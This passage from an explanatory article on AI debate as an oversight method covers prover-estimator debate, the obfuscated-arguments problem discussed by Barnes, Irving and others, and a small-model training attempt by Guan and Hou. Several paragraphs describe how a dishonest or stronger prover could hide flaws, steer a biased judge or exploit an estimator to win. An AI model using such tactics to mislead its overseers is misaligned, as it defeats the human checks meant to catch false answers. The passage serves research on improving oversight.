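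Li and colleagues' critic uses the structure of the argument to work out how often to check each subclaim, without having to judge how likely the subclaims are. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the critic has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer in a single debate, so about 190 debates would catch it 95% of the time. With ten necessary subclaims at every level, the chance may be only 1 in 1,000, and the critic would need about 3,000 debates for the same 95%, or three for every claim at the bottom. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could do better by using the critic's ability to answer the subclaims.

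### Does this solve the obfuscation problem?

Brown-Cohen and Irving presented the protocol on the AI Alignment Forum in June 2025. Beth Barnes, who had run the human debates in which obfuscated arguments appeared, commented that she was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also called the title of their paper "a bit misleading". Irving replied that he agreed with her comment. Barnes had expected them to change the title, but the corrected version has the same title.

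Jacob Pfau asked Barnes why she didn't see the result as a bigger advance. He suggested that she might already have known that obfuscation threatens only completeness, or might have thought the estimator in the proof was too impractical. Barnes answered that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post. She had always seen the problem as one of completeness, and had never denied that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

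Base-rate rejection is one way to ignore such arguments. By Barnes's standard, a protocol makes progress only if it lets the judge accept more honest arguments without accepting obfuscated ones. Prover-estimator debate meets this standard for long, stable arguments but not for long conjunctions. When Thomas Kwa asked which claims might lack a stable argument, Barnes replied that the definition rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct.

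How much this matters depends on how often honest debaters can find stable arguments. Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also thought her recipe for obfuscating any claim might not work in practice. But she found it easy to think of things a model might know without having a compact, stable argument for them, and gave the example of learning to translate a language without translated examples.

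Pfau suggested a way to measure how often stable arguments exist. Researchers could ask debaters whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, and show the textbook's proof to the debaters but not to the judge. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence would look like in that case.

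Barnes also hoped for a protocol that detects when the debaters would know where to look for a flaw. In the RSA-2048 example, they would know where to look in the primality proof but not among the ranges of possible factors. Such a protocol could accept some long conjunctions that stability rules out, but it would still have to reject answers for which a model has no argument that people can understand.

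Another commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens to soundness if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters have the same knowledge and similar computing power, as two copies of one model might. If the prover is much stronger, it could make arguments that the estimator can't defend against. In the example of 20 subclaims, if only the prover knew which one was false, it could choose a true one every time, say the estimator's 95% was too low, and always gain 0.05.

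Charlie Steiner asked about a judge with a systematic bias, such as a tendency to believe positively worded claims. The prover writes the subclaims and chooses which to pursue, so it could steer the debate towards claims that the judge will get wrong. Irving called this a big issue and gave an example from AI safety research, where people tend to be too optimistic about whether a new safety method will work. With a biased judge, a debate can reward a wrong answer even if both debaters predict the judge's verdicts perfectly.

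### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play both roles. They used QuALITY, which has multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The prover claimed that a certain answer was correct and broke that claim into subclaims. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, replaced the human judge, and a majority vote over several checks settled the final claim.

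The prover and the estimator both began as copies of a Llama model with about one billion parameters. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to match the stronger models' verdicts on the subclaims. They rewarded the prover for reaching correct answers and for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged.

Neither debater learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 0.6, only slightly better than chance. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. When Guan and Hou then tried models with three billion and eight billion parameters, the estimator's errors still fluctuated widely and the prover's reward stayed near zero.

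A sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model suggests why. The first subclaim didn't represent the main claim, and the next had little to do with the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, although it could read the passage. If the subclaims don't bear on the answer, a verdict on the last one is weak evidence of whether the answer is right, and the prover can't learn much from its reward.

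Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives in theory don't guarantee that models will learn the intended strategies. That concern is fair because the proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists. They also argue that the failure is structural and not just a result of small models, but their experiments can't establish this. All three models were small by 2026 standards, and training the largest for just 120 steps took four days. They trained the smallest for up to 100 steps and updated its prover only every fifth step, so at most 20 times.

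The experiment is even weaker evidence about obfuscation. Guan and Hou kept the debates shallow to save computing power, which left little room to hide a flaw, and they didn't include arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. Completeness assumes that the prover can answer its subclaims and arrange them into a stable argument. These provers couldn't, so the experiment didn't test whether an honest prover with a good argument would earn its reward. It also didn't test whether a capable estimator could stop a prover from benefiting from a flaw that neither could find.

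Guan and Hou don't think their results refute the protocol. They recommend first making the final verdicts reliable, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and only then training both debaters together. Once that training is stable, they would add hidden flaws and deeper debates.
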